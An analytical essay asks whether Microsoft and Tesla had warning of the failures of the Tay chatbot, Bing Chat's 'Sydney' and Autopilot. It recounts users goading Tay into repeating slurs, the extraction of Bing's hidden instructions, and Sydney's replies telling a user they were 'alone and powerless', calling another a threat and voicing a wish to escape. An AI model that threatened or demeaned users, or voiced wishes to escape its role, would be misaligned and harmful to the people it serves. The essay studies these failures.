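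Cases of software learning bad language are rarer. SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot, became a hit in Thailand in early 2012 and began to swear and insult politicians. The Nation explained that it "memorises answers taught to it by users", and its developer agreed to erase a list of Thai curse words, according to PRI (2012). This is close to Tay's second weakness, but people taught SimSimi new sentences through a manual entry form (The Next Web, 2016), while Tay learned from ordinary conversation.

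The 2014 game Bot or Not? resembles Tay even more closely. Players guessed whether their chat partner was a person or a bot, and the bot learned from its earlier conversations. After the game spread on Reddit, its maker, Anthony Garvan, greeted the bot and got a racial slur in reply. A handful of players had worked out that the bot would reuse their phrases and had spammed it with racist messages. But Garvan told this story on March 24, 2016, the day after Tay's launch, according to a Washington Post article republished by NDTV. Before then, Microsoft could have learned of it only from players' comments about a small online game.

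The same article lists IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer. In about 2011, a researcher fed it the whole Urban Dictionary, an online collection of slang. Watson could not tell polite language from profanity and used a swear word in a test, so the team removed the dictionary. The case shows that a system can pick up foul language from its sources, but it is a weak precursor to Tay because IBM chose the source and no user was trying to corrupt Watson. Miller and colleagues compare Tay with Google Photos because it labeled pictures of Black people "gorillas" in 2015, but that is an even weaker precursor for the same reason.

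### What Microsoft had seen for itself

Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot for bad language before it released Tay. In December 2006 it invited children to chat with an automated Santa Claus (*For a Jolly Good Time, Chat With Santa on Windows Live Messenger*, Microsoft, 2006). A year later a reader of The Register, a British technology site, reported that Santa had brought up oral sex with two underage girls who were chatting about pizza. A writer for the site got the same response by repeatedly inviting Santa to eat pizza. *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa* (Mintz, 2007) reports that Microsoft's engineers tried to clean up the bot's vocabulary, were not satisfied with the result and shut it down. A company spokesman blamed someone "pushing this thing to make it do things it wasn't supposed to do" and said that some of Microsoft's cheekier bots "may repeat certain things back".

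Microsoft's statement in CBS News' *Sexual Santa-bot; Microsoft Surely on the Naughty List* makes clear that its Santa chatbot's words came from a script. The bot sent them in private chats. The episode happened more than eight years before Tay and involved a different product team. It shows that the company once knew strangers would goad its chatbots, but not that anyone working on Tay remembered.

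Much better evidence dates from just before the launch. In late January 2016, Deborah Harrison, one of eight writers of US dialogue for Microsoft's assistant Cortana, told a conference how the team dealt with abusive users. Many early questions to Cortana had been about its sex life, so the writers planned replies to shut such conversations down. They had also asked human assistants how they handled harassment. *Even virtual assistants are sexually harassed* (Kelly, 2016) reported the talk on February 5, 47 days before Tay went online.

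The article also covers Robin, another company's voice assistant for drivers, which had held more than 100 million conversations. Its chief executive found in the data that one group of users enjoyed making Robin repeat profanities. This is the same "repeat after me" trick, but without a public audience. The article was largely about Cortana, so somebody at Microsoft probably read it, though not necessarily anyone who worked on Tay.

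| Earlier episode | Date | What it shares with Tay | What differs | Can Microsoft be shown to have known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Santa | December 2007 | Users provoked a Microsoft bot | Scripted words, private chats | Yes, but not Tay's team |
| Watson | About 2011 | Software absorbed profanity | No hostile users | No |
| SimSimi | Early 2012 | Bot repeated what users taught it | Manual teaching | No |
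| Mountain Dew poll | 2012 | Pranksters, praise of Hitler | No bot | No |
| Bot or Not? | 2014 | Bot learned slurs from players | Small game, story told after Tay | No |
| Patriots' jerseys | November 2014 | Automatic post of a user's slur | No conversation or learning | No |
| #MakeItHappy | February 2015 | Twitter account reposted Nazi text | No learning | No |
| Abuse of Cortana | January 2016 | Users abused a Microsoft assistant | No public posts | Yes, but not Tay's team |

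A "no" in the last column means that no public record shows Microsoft knew of the episode. The Coca-Cola episode got so much coverage that it would be odd if nobody at Microsoft had heard of it.

This list contains only failures, so it cannot show how likely a bot like Tay was to fail. Data from ordinary use of an earlier chatbot are better evidence of how likely people were to try to make such a bot fail. *Rude awakening for art of artificial intelligence* (Tysome, 2006) reports an analysis by Antonella De Angeli, a lecturer at Manchester University, of conversations with Jabberwacky, an award-winning chatbot whose programmer had programmed it to avoid sexual terms. She found that 11% of the conversations were pornographic and 10% of the words were offensive. Even if only 1% of Tay's 96,000 tweets had answered a hostile message, that would have been 960 attempts in a day.

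### What botmakers already did, and what they said later

For "How to Make a Bot That Isn't Racist", published by Motherboard on March 25, 2016, Sarah Jeong interviewed well-known makers of Twitter bots. They were scathing about Microsoft, but they spoke after Tay had failed. The habits they had adopted before they knew about Tay are better evidence of what Microsoft should have expected.

Rob Dubbin ran Olivia Taters, a Twitter bot that imitated a teenage girl and, according to Ftrain, came before Tay. Olivia replied only to people who had agreed to hear from a bot by following it. Dubbin filtered its language, adjusted the filter whenever something offensive got through, and deleted bad tweets by hand. Most of the botmakers Jeong interviewed also deleted offensive tweets by hand, according to an extract in Boing Boing (2016).

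Darius Kazemi avoided much of the problem by designing most of his bots not to talk to people directly. *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (Rosenberg, 2016) quotes his explanation that he also made them seem inhuman, because an insult hurts less from an obvious machine. Microsoft instead gave Tay the persona of a young woman. Kazemi also wrote Wordfilter, a free tool described by The Daily Dot, which discards a message if any part of it matches a list of banned strings.

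Parker Higgins had abandoned a bot that would have used old sheet music from the New York Public Library, because too much of the music was racist. This shows that careful botmakers checked their source material, but Microsoft could not have learned from the example, because Jeong's article was the first public account of it, as Higgins notes in *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard* (2016).

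The later opinions deserve less weight. The computer scientist Kris Hammond said "I can't believe they didn't see this coming" in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016), which is close to a textbook example of hindsight. Higgins told Jeong that keeping a bot from using slurs takes only "one more line" of code. That may be true of a fixed list of slurs, but Dubbin found that Olivia kept producing offensive statements his filter did not cover, and some of Tay's worst posts, such as one wishing death on feminists, did not depend on a slur.

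Another botmaker, Alex Champandard, who ran a bot that painted pictures, said in Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that people could make most reply bots produce incendiary tweets. xAI's Grok produced some on the same platform in 2025. This makes Microsoft's engineers look less unusual, but it doesn't help the company much. If most reply bots had the weakness, a team about to release one to the whole of Twitter had good reason to look for it. A hobbyist could also accept the risk more easily, because a small bot that goes wrong offends a few people before its owner deletes the tweet.

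### The verdict on the four tests

The first test, whether a record predates the failure, is the easiest to pass. Journalists covered the Santa, SimSimi, Mountain Dew, Patriots and Coca-Cola episodes as they happened, and Kelly's article about Cortana and Robin appeared almost seven weeks before Tay's launch. Garvan's account of Bot or Not? and the botmakers' criticisms of Microsoft don't pass, because they came after Tay failed.

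There is no proof that the warning from any single episode reached the people who approved the release. Such proof matters less because Lee wrote in his apology that Microsoft "had prepared for many types of abuses," which means the company expected hostile users. No public evidence shows that those in charge knew Tay would repeat any sentence on request. If they did know, the failure was much less excusable than Lee's account suggests.

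Tay's two weaknesses were not equally foreseeable. Microsoft could have foreseen the abuse of "repeat after me" almost in detail. Coca-Cola's account had reposted Nazi text for strangers on Twitter a year earlier, and Robin's users had shown that people enjoy making an assistant swear. Tay also learned abuse from users and directed it at people who had not provoked it. Microsoft could have foreseen this general kind of failure, chiefly from SimSimi. But no well-known earlier bot had both learned from conversation and had a large public audience, and a forecaster could in good faith have underestimated how fast that combination would go wrong.

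The last question is whether Microsoft could have taken a practical precaution, and here its position is weakest. It could have blocked any outgoing message that closely copied the message it answered. This rule would have worked for any slur, whether the copying was a feature or a habit, and Tay would have lost little more than the ability to repeat what users said. Microsoft could also have had people check the posts. Dubbin thought his own hands-on approach would be impossible at Tay's speed, but Microsoft had more staff. At 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, Tay posted about 100 a minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, 17 people working at once could have kept up, and a slower bot would have needed fewer. Miller and colleagues add that review before posting would have left the attackers unable to tell whether they had succeeded, which would have removed much of the appeal.

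Stopping Tay from learning until staff had reviewed its conversations would have been a heavier burden, because the purpose of the experiment was rapid learning from the public. Microsoft can be faulted without claiming that it should have done this or cancelled the launch. Hindsight may exaggerate how likely the attackers were to succeed, but it hardly exaggerates how likely they were to try, and the lighter precautions would have cost little for a company of Microsoft's size. Microsoft should therefore have expected the abuse and released Tay with a block on copying and with staff monitoring it. Tay would probably still have posted something offensive now and then, as Olivia Taters did, but staff could have deleted the post and switched the bot off.

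## Did tests in India warn Microsoft about Bing Chat?

Bing Chat has a precursor that involved the product itself, whereas the closest precursors to Tay involved other products. In November 2022, almost eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about an early version of the chatbot, quoting replies much like the ones that made headlines in February 2023. A senior Microsoft executive later said he had not known of any such complaint. How much the complaint proves depends mainly on which model wrote those replies and who at Microsoft heard about them.

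### From the first tests to the cap

Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 under the code name Sydney. It did not reveal these tests at first, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023). When the complaint appeared on November 23, 2022, a support agent replied that she wasn't sure she understood it and asked whether it was about Bing. A week later, Microsoft's partner OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chatbots became a worldwide craze.

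On February 7, 2023, Microsoft opened the limited preview of Bing Chat. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, which Microsoft confirmed five weeks later (Fortune, 2023). Within days users were publishing strange conversations. In the best known, which lasted two hours, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It also claimed he was "not happily married" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Another user, Marvin von Hagen, had published the chatbot's hidden instructions. When he asked what it thought of him, it called him a potential threat to its integrity. On February 17 Microsoft capped sessions at 5 exchanges.

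| Date | Event | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft starts testing Sydney in India | February 2023 |
| 2022 | Microsoft tries an early GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without a prior joint safety review | June 2024 |
| November 23, 2022 | A user complains about Sydney on Microsoft's forum | The same day, though few people noticed until February 20, 2023 |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The same day |
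| Before the launch | OpenAI advises Microsoft to go slowly | June 2023 |
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft opens the Bing Chat preview | The same day |
| Mid-February 2023 | Users publish hostile and intimate conversations | At once |
| February 17, 2023 | Microsoft caps sessions at 5 exchanges | The same day |

### The complaint beside the later conversations

The user, who posted as Deepa Gupta, wrote that Sydney "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. Gupta warned the bot that its behavior might be reported, and it replied that nobody would listen or care and that Gupta was "alone and powerless" and "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the user delusional or paranoid. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply, in which the bot called itself "perfect and superior" and beyond the user's feedback.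 Matsakis found another user on the forum who wanted the bot removed or completely fixed.

Willison thought the thread showed all the misbehavior that came to light in February. He was right about the hostility, since anyone who had read the thread in November could have predicted the later insults almost word for word. But the published extracts contain no declaration of love, so the same reader would probably not have predicted Roose's conversation. Both cases fit a somewhat broader description, in which a search assistant drops its task and starts talking about itself and its relationship with the user. That description is still narrow enough to suggest a precaution, such as having the bot change the subject.

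The inputs are harder to compare. Microsoft blamed the February failures on long sessions, and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* linked those failures to the November complaints at the time. The replies that Gupta quoted answer several messages, so they came from a conversation rather than a single question. But nobody has established how many questions came before the first insult, and similar replies can have different triggers.

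The thread could also be a fake. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote that he first suspected a hoax. The date is the best argument against a hoax. Gupta posted before ChatGPT existed and more than two months before anyone had published a hostile conversation with Bing Chat, so a forger would have had to invent Sydney's later manner without an example to copy. The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

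On February 19, 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to the thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

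His claim was false but probably sincere. An executive who knew about the thread would have been foolish to publicly deny something anyone could look up on his company's website. His concession also implies that Microsoft had analyzed the feedback from its tests but overlooked the relevant part.

### Which model wrote the replies?

If an older, weaker model insulted Gupta, Microsoft was about to replace it, and its engineers could reasonably have hoped the new one would behave better. If an early GPT-4 did it, Microsoft had a report on nearly the same system it launched in February.

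Microsoft has described the India tests in three different ways. In February 2023, it said it had tested a chat feature there "based on earlier models". In June 2024, Roose (2024), the columnist from the two-hour conversation, reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Kokotajlo also said that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald's copy of the article includes only this denial from Microsoft.

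After the article came out, Shaw reversed himself. He said Microsoft had found, after "more research", that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. (A flight is a trial on a limited group of users.) Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, cited this admission in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2024, but some later coverage gets its date wrong. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places it after an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026.

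The February 2023 statement and the final one can both be true. GPT-4 did not exist in late 2020, so Sydney must have started on an older model, and Microsoft then added an early GPT-4 for some users in 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August, so the flight could easily have been under way when Gupta posted in November, though nobody has tied the complaint to it. "Mixed in" also suggests that people in the flight may have received some answers from GPT-4 and others from an older system. The replies Gupta received probably came from an early GPT-4, because they closely resemble the February conversations, but this is a guess based on style.

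The change of model also weakens Parakhin's original defense. Even if there had been no complaints in a year, most users would have been talking to other models for at least part of that time, so the lack of complaints would be little evidence about GPT-4. A small test of the new model might produce no complaints even if it misbehaved fairly often, because few people used it and most people don't report a rude answer. Because Microsoft kept the name Sydney when it changed the model, the safety record looked longer than it was.

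### The skipped review

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models above certain capability thresholds before their first release or later deployment in a product. In *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, written for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021. A test on members of the public in India would seem to require a review. But Microsoft also wrote that it kept refining the process, so the rules in 2022 may have been looser than the ones it described a year later.

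Shaw admitted that the board had not reviewed the India tests beforehand and said that the tests received approval later. Kokotajlo claimed that the board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the system out more widely.

If this is accurate, it matters more than the forum thread, because the safety board, which Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI, existed to decide whether models were fit for release. A support agent who had never heard of Sydney was unlikely to be able to stop a launch. But Kokotajlo was partly repeating what others had told him, and the reports are not public. Roose's updated article describes Microsoft as having confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations, but the statements it quotes from Shaw confirm only the model and the missing review, and do not mention any reports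 of strange behavior.

The New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz adds evidence that people at OpenAI took the omission seriously. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took OpenAI board member Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during the many hours of briefing she had just attended. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the matter was "completely ignored".

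None of this shows what a review would have found. Reviewers looking at the model before the trial would not have had Gupta's complaint, because Gupta had not yet talked to the model. But they would have known about the trial and could have asked who would read the feedback. According to Kokotajlo, they instead learned about the trial from the feedback.

Microsoft did review Bing Chat before launching it. Shaw said that a predecessor of the safety board reviewed and approved the release in early 2023. According to Microsoft's summit document, the joint process covered GPT-4, several rounds of hostile testing preceded the preview, and the company runs a separate safety review of the finished product. So reviewers approved a chatbot with no effective limit on conversation length a few months after the India tests. The public evidence doesn't show whether they were unaware of the complaints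 or knew about them and thought a limited preview was enough of a precaution.

### OpenAI's advice

OpenAI also seems to have warned Microsoft directly. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) carried a news agency's summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing. OpenAI cautioned that it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses, which Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* calls "inaccurate or bizarre". According to Madhyamam, The New Yorker found that OpenAI had also advised against the India test.

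OpenAI had trained the model, and most teams at Microsoft had no access to its code or inner workings, so OpenAI's opinion deserved attention. But the story appeared four months after Bing Chat's troubles, when OpenAI had good reason to want people to know it had urged caution. OpenAI also had a competing product, ChatGPT, so Microsoft's managers might have suspected that its advice to slow down was partly self-interested.

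The warning was also very general. Everyone who worked with language models in 2022 knew that they sometimes produced bizarre text. A prediction of "bizarre responses" was a reason to delay the release or keep it small, and Microsoft could argue that it kept the release small by using a waiting list and a limited preview. The prediction did not indicate that the trouble would come in long personal conversations. Gupta's complaint was much more useful in this respect because it included the replies.

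### Long conversations and conversations for fun

Microsoft's explanation of the failures conflated two kinds of input shift, in length and in purpose. People talked to the bot for much longer than a search normally takes, and they talked to it for entertainment. These shifts often coincide, as they did in Roose's conversation, but either can occur alone. Someone comparing laptops may ask twenty dry questions in a row, and someone who is bored may ask the bot about its feelings in the first message.

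In its post about the first week, Microsoft gave two reasons why conversations went wrong. In very long sessions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also tended to mirror the user's tone, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Length alone explains only the confusion. An argumentative user could presumably trigger the mirroring much sooner, so Gupta's quarrel with Sydney would fit that explanation even if it was short.

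Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, suggested that the company could not have found the problem with long sessions before the launch, telling Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, made a similar argument that month. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes his remark that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab, so a company has to test it with people.

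Scott and Mehdi are right that Microsoft could not have learned in a laboratory how many people would spend two hours talking to a search engine. But a tester could have found out what happens in a long conversation by having one, and fifteen questions take well under an hour. According to Microsoft's summit document, testers who were not trying to break the system "extensively probed" it before the preview for problems that might arise in innocent use. Either none of them kept a conversation going for long, or some did and what they found did not lead Microsoft to set a limit.

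Long conversations were uncommon but not exotic. In a product with a million conversations, the 1% that ran to 50 or more messages would be 10,000. The share that reached 15 questions must have been at least as large, and was probably larger. If testers had behaved like ordinary users, a sample of only 300 conversations would have had a 95% chance of including at least one with 50 messages, since

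1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Unlike ordinary users, testers working through a checklist stop when they finish it. Asking a few of them to keep talking to the chatbot would remedy this, and it requires no knowledge of what will go wrong.

Microsoft's statement that it "didn't fully envision" social entertainment is less convincing. Gupta had not been searching for anything when Sydney turned hostile. By February the public had been playing with ChatGPT for more than two months, and the Journal reported that some people argued at the time that Bing could benefit from what OpenAI had learned from ChatGPT's users. Microsoft also knew from XiaoIce that people confide in chatbots. Some of its staff may have assumed that a search engine would attract more businesslike conversation, but personal chat was plainly foreseeable as a class of input.

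Microsoft had a class-level limit for each kind of shift within ten days of the launch. The cap on exchanges dealt with length. Mollman reports that Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or Sydney, saying it preferred not to continue the conversation. The cap alone would not have been enough, because a bot that mirrors a hostile user can presumably say something nasty within five exchanges.

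### Signal or noise?

Among all the feedback from a long test in several countries, one or two complaints look like noise. Matsakis, who is otherwise critical of Microsoft, thinks its executives "can be forgiven" for not reading a few forum posts. Critics found the thread only after Bing Chat had failed, and nobody has counted similar complaints about chatbots that never caused a scandal.

But Parakhin's defense is hard to reconcile with the idea that the complaint was lost among other feedback. If Microsoft had received no other feedback of this type, Gupta's post was new information, not one of hundreds of similar posts that had turned out to be harmless. If there had been many similar posts, Microsoft had a pattern to investigate. Only the mass of unrelated posts about Bing could have hidden the complaint, and that is a sorting problem, which has no bearing on how much the complaint was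 worth once somebody had read it.

Some of the obstacles to finding the complaint were mundane. The thread's title spelled the bot's name "Sidney", so an automatic search of titles for "Sydney" would have missed it. The support agent evidently did not recognize the name in either spelling. A company that tests a product under a code name can't expect its ordinary support staff to understand complaints about it unless it tells them about the test. If it doesn't tell them, it needs to give the testers somewhere else to write.

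The complaint showed that the system could produce hostile replies, but not how often. The exchange might have represented one conversation in a hundred or one in a million. The sensible response would have been to try to reproduce it by comparing Sydney to Sofia and threatening to report it. If an engineer had made 100 attempts without a hostile reply, it would have been fairly safe to conclude that this approach provoked one less than about 3% of the time, because at a rate of 3% there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one in 100 attempts. If the hostility had returned in the first few attempts, Microsoft would have seen privately in November the behavior that caused the scandal in February.

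Following up on the complaint would have taken one engineer perhaps a day or two. The complaint was specific and somewhat credible, which was enough to justify that time, whether or not it predicted a scandal.

### What the warnings were worth

Gupta's post clearly predates the launch. It appeared on Microsoft's own website 76 days earlier, and an archive preserves the text. OpenAI's advice and the reports to the safety board are known only from what people told journalists in 2023 and 2024. Those accounts may well be accurate, but hindsight could have made the warnings sound clearer than they were, and no document from the time is public.

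The bot's replies in the complaint closely resembled those in the later failure, but it is less certain that similar inputs provoked them. Microsoft could have foreseen the insults in detail if the right person had read the thread. It could have foreseen only in general terms that the bot would declare love to users and that long sessions tended to go wrong. OpenAI's warning about bizarre responses was even less specific. Microsoft had learned from Tay, which Scott has called a catalyzing event for the company, that people provoke chatbots, but not that a chatbot could become hostile to a user who was merely chatting with it.

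Microsoft could easily have capped the length of chat sessions from the opening day, since it did so in the second week. The cap angered many users, and some called the product useless. Microsoft gradually raised the limit to 30 exchanges per session, but it could also have started low at launch and raised the limit as it learned more. The harm at stake was modest, mostly upset users and bad publicity, so the argument for opening the preview with a cap is much stronger than the argument for cancelling it.

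The case that Microsoft was warned is weakest on whether the warnings reached the people who decided on the release. OpenAI's advice reached someone at Microsoft if the Journal's report is correct, and the safety board heard about strange behavior if Kokotajlo's is. The people in charge had therefore probably heard that the model could behave oddly, but in terms general enough that they could accept the risk. There is no evidence that any of them had seen the replies Gupta posted, and Parakhin's tweet is fairly good evidence that he had not. Microsoft arguably still had notice in the legal sense, because Gupta had posted the replies on the company's own forum. The only representative known to have answered the post asked whether it had anything to do with Bing.

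## Did earlier Autopilot crashes give warning of later ones?

After the Williston crash, federal investigators sent Tesla two recommended changes to Autopilot. Seventeen months later, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under another trailer crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver also died. Tesla clearly received its warnings, whereas it is hard to show that a warning about Bing Chat reached anyone who could have acted on it. The dispute over the Tesla crashes is about whether the company or the drivers were responsible for preventing them.

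### Why a crossing trailer was hard to detect

Autopilot, which Tesla released in October 2015, combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the speed the driver sets and slows behind a slower vehicle, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Automatic emergency braking is a separate feature that works whether or not Autopilot is on.

On the 2015 Model S that crashed at Williston, the emergency brakes came on only if the camera and the radar both detected an obstacle. In its closing report on the crash, *ODI Resume* (2017), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, discussed why the system failed. The camera's software recognized vehicles by comparing them with a large collection of images of rear ends, and the radar's designers had meant it to detect vehicles traveling in the same direction as the Tesla. A crossing trailer is side-on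 to the camera and moves across the radar's path. Engineers could not simply make the system less selective, because a car that brakes hard for a harmless object can cause a crash.

Engineers had known for years that automatic emergency braking handled crossing vehicles poorly. A project that NHTSA sponsored from 2007 tested emergency braking in several kinds of collision and published its final report in 2011. None of the systems responded reliably to crossing vehicles, which they usually recognized "very late or not at all", and the researchers did not expect carmakers to solve the problem soon. After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their cars up to model year 2016, and none had designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic. Tesla's technology was therefore no worse than its competitors' in this respect, but the limits of such systems were public four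 years before Autopilot went on sale.

Crossing traffic is also common. The National Transportation Safety Board cited an estimate that intersection crashes make up 36% of all crashes. Eighty-four crashes, four of them fatal, had occurred in five years on the ten miles of highway around the Williston site.

### Williston and the 2017 recommendations

The Williston driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip. In that time the system detected his hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times and followed up with a chime six times, but a brief touch of the wheel was enough to stop the warnings. The NTSB calculated that the car driver and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react.

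The crash happened on US-27A, a four-lane highway with a median but also intersections and private driveways. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads". Vehicles enter and leave a limited-access road only by ramps, so it has no crossing traffic. The car did not enforce this instruction, although it used GPS and commercial map data to sort roads into types. It classed US-27A as a "preferred roadway", where it would have let the driver set a speed of up to 90 mph. Earlier in the trip, on a road with no center divider, it did no more than cap his speed at 5 mph above the limit.

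The NTSB adopted its report on September 12, 2017, and issued its recommendations to Tesla on September 28, according to a letter quoted in Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?* Two of the recommendations went to six companies that sold Level 2 systems: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. In H-17-41, the NTSB asked them to build in safeguards that limit such a system to the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain). For Autopilot, the most important of these conditions was the type of road. In H-17-42, the NTSB asked for a better way to tell whether the driver was paying attention, since people can touch a steering wheel without looking at the road. It also asked NHTSA to find a way to check that carmakers had put the limits in place.

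In guidance from 2014, before Autopilot existed, NHTSA advised designers of Level 2 systems to consider restricting them on roads outside their intended use. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told NHTSA that driving systems should enforce such limits themselves "rather than relying on users to do so".

Tesla had already acted on driver inattention before the recommendations arrived. In September 2016, less than five months after the Williston crash, it sent its cars a software update, version 8. At highway speeds, the first warning now came after two or three minutes without a hand on the wheel, instead of one to five. A driver who needed three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until the car was restarted. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told reporters that improvements to the radar would likely have detected the Williston trailer, according to Levin (2019), in *Latest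 Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*. But drivers could still turn Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough.

### The later crashes

| Crash | What the car hit | Recommendations by then | Tesla's response by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain View, March 2018 | Barrier at a freeway exit | Road limits and better driver monitoring, to Tesla and five other carmakers | Earlier warnings in version 8, no reply to the NTSB |
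| Delray Beach, March 2019 | Trailer crossing a highway | The same | Still no reply and no road limit |
| Warrenton, July 2023 | Trailer crossing a highway | The same, plus a defect evaluation of Autopilot and standards for driver monitoring, to NHTSA | No reply as of October 2021, and no road limit that prevented the crash |

On March 23, 2018, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane on US-101, a freeway in Mountain View, California, and into the paved area between the main road and an exit. The car hit a barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to the driver's distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It adds that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver made it easier for him to stop paying attention.

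Restricting Autopilot by road type would not have prevented this crash, because Tesla intended the system for freeways like US-101, but better monitoring of drivers might have. The crash came less than six months after the recommendations, which was enough time to change the warnings again but perhaps not to introduce a new way of monitoring drivers.

The Mountain View driver had earlier complained of a malfunction at the same spot. This is the most specific precursor in the Autopilot cases, since it involved the same car, driver and place. If he told Tesla, the company had notice of this particular failure, but if he told only friends or family, the complaint shows that he knew of the danger and Tesla did not. The complaint also helps Tesla's defense, because a driver who has seen his car malfunction somewhere has a special reason to watch the road there.

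The 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, was much more like the one in Williston. At 6:17 a.m. on March 1, a truck pulled out of a farm's private driveway and began to cross US 441 at about 11 mph. A Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of its trailer at 69 mph and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports that about 34 intersections and driveways opened onto the five-mile stretch of highway around the site. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* describes the sequence of events as closely resembling the Williston crash.

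After the Williston crash, Tesla said Autopilot had failed to detect the trailer because it blended in with the bright sky behind it, according to Overdrive's *NTSB*. That explanation did not fit the Delray Beach crash, which happened before sunrise. Tesla told investigators that Autopilot's vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" and that it had not designed the Model 3's emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic (Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020)). The weakness therefore extended to crossing vehicles in general, as the 2011 tests had suggested, and Musk's confidence in the new radar proved misplaced for a later model.

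Of the two Florida drivers, the one at Williston had used Autopilot for more than half an hour with his hands mostly off the wheel. The one at Delray Beach turned on cruise control only 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no pressure on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, which Tesla said was too short a time to trigger a warning. Even the much stricter United Nations regulation that the NTSB had described in 2017 would not have helped, because it called for a first warning after 15 seconds. A camera that watched the driver's eyes might have reacted in time, but this would have been unnecessary if the car had refused to turn on Autopilot on US 441.

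The recommendation to monitor drivers better was thus more useful for Mountain View, and the one to limit which roads Autopilot could be used on was more useful for Delray Beach. In *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB lists Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing cause at Delray Beach. It also faults NHTSA for not developing a way to check such limits.

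### What Tesla said to the safety board

In February 2020 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, complained that 881 days had passed since the recommendations and "we've heard nothing" from Tesla. The board asks for an answer within 90 days. Engadget's *NTSB chair eviscerates Tesla for inaction over Autopilot concerns* (2020) reports that he praised Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW for responding promptly. KQED reports that Tesla was the only one of the six companies not to respond. Krisher's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021) reports that Sumwalt's successor, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Musk in October 2021 that Tesla had still not responded.

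The other companies replied to the NTSB's recommendations, but they may have changed less than the contrast with Tesla suggests. In its August 2019 report, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the NTSB rated their answers on driver monitoring as acceptable because they had explained their systems and their efforts to reduce misuse. It did not report that they had all adopted something better than steering-wheel sensors. Tesla had also changed its warnings on its own initiative before the recommendations, but it kept the method that the NTSB criticized.

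Tesla's managers appear to have known of the proposals despite the company's silence. In May 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that Tesla had rejected eye tracking because it was ineffective, not because of its cost (The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech*). In her letter, Homendy criticized Tesla for claiming that Autopilot needed no road limit because it was a Level 2 system whose driver had to pay attention. Tesla had apparently considered that recommendation and disagreed with it.

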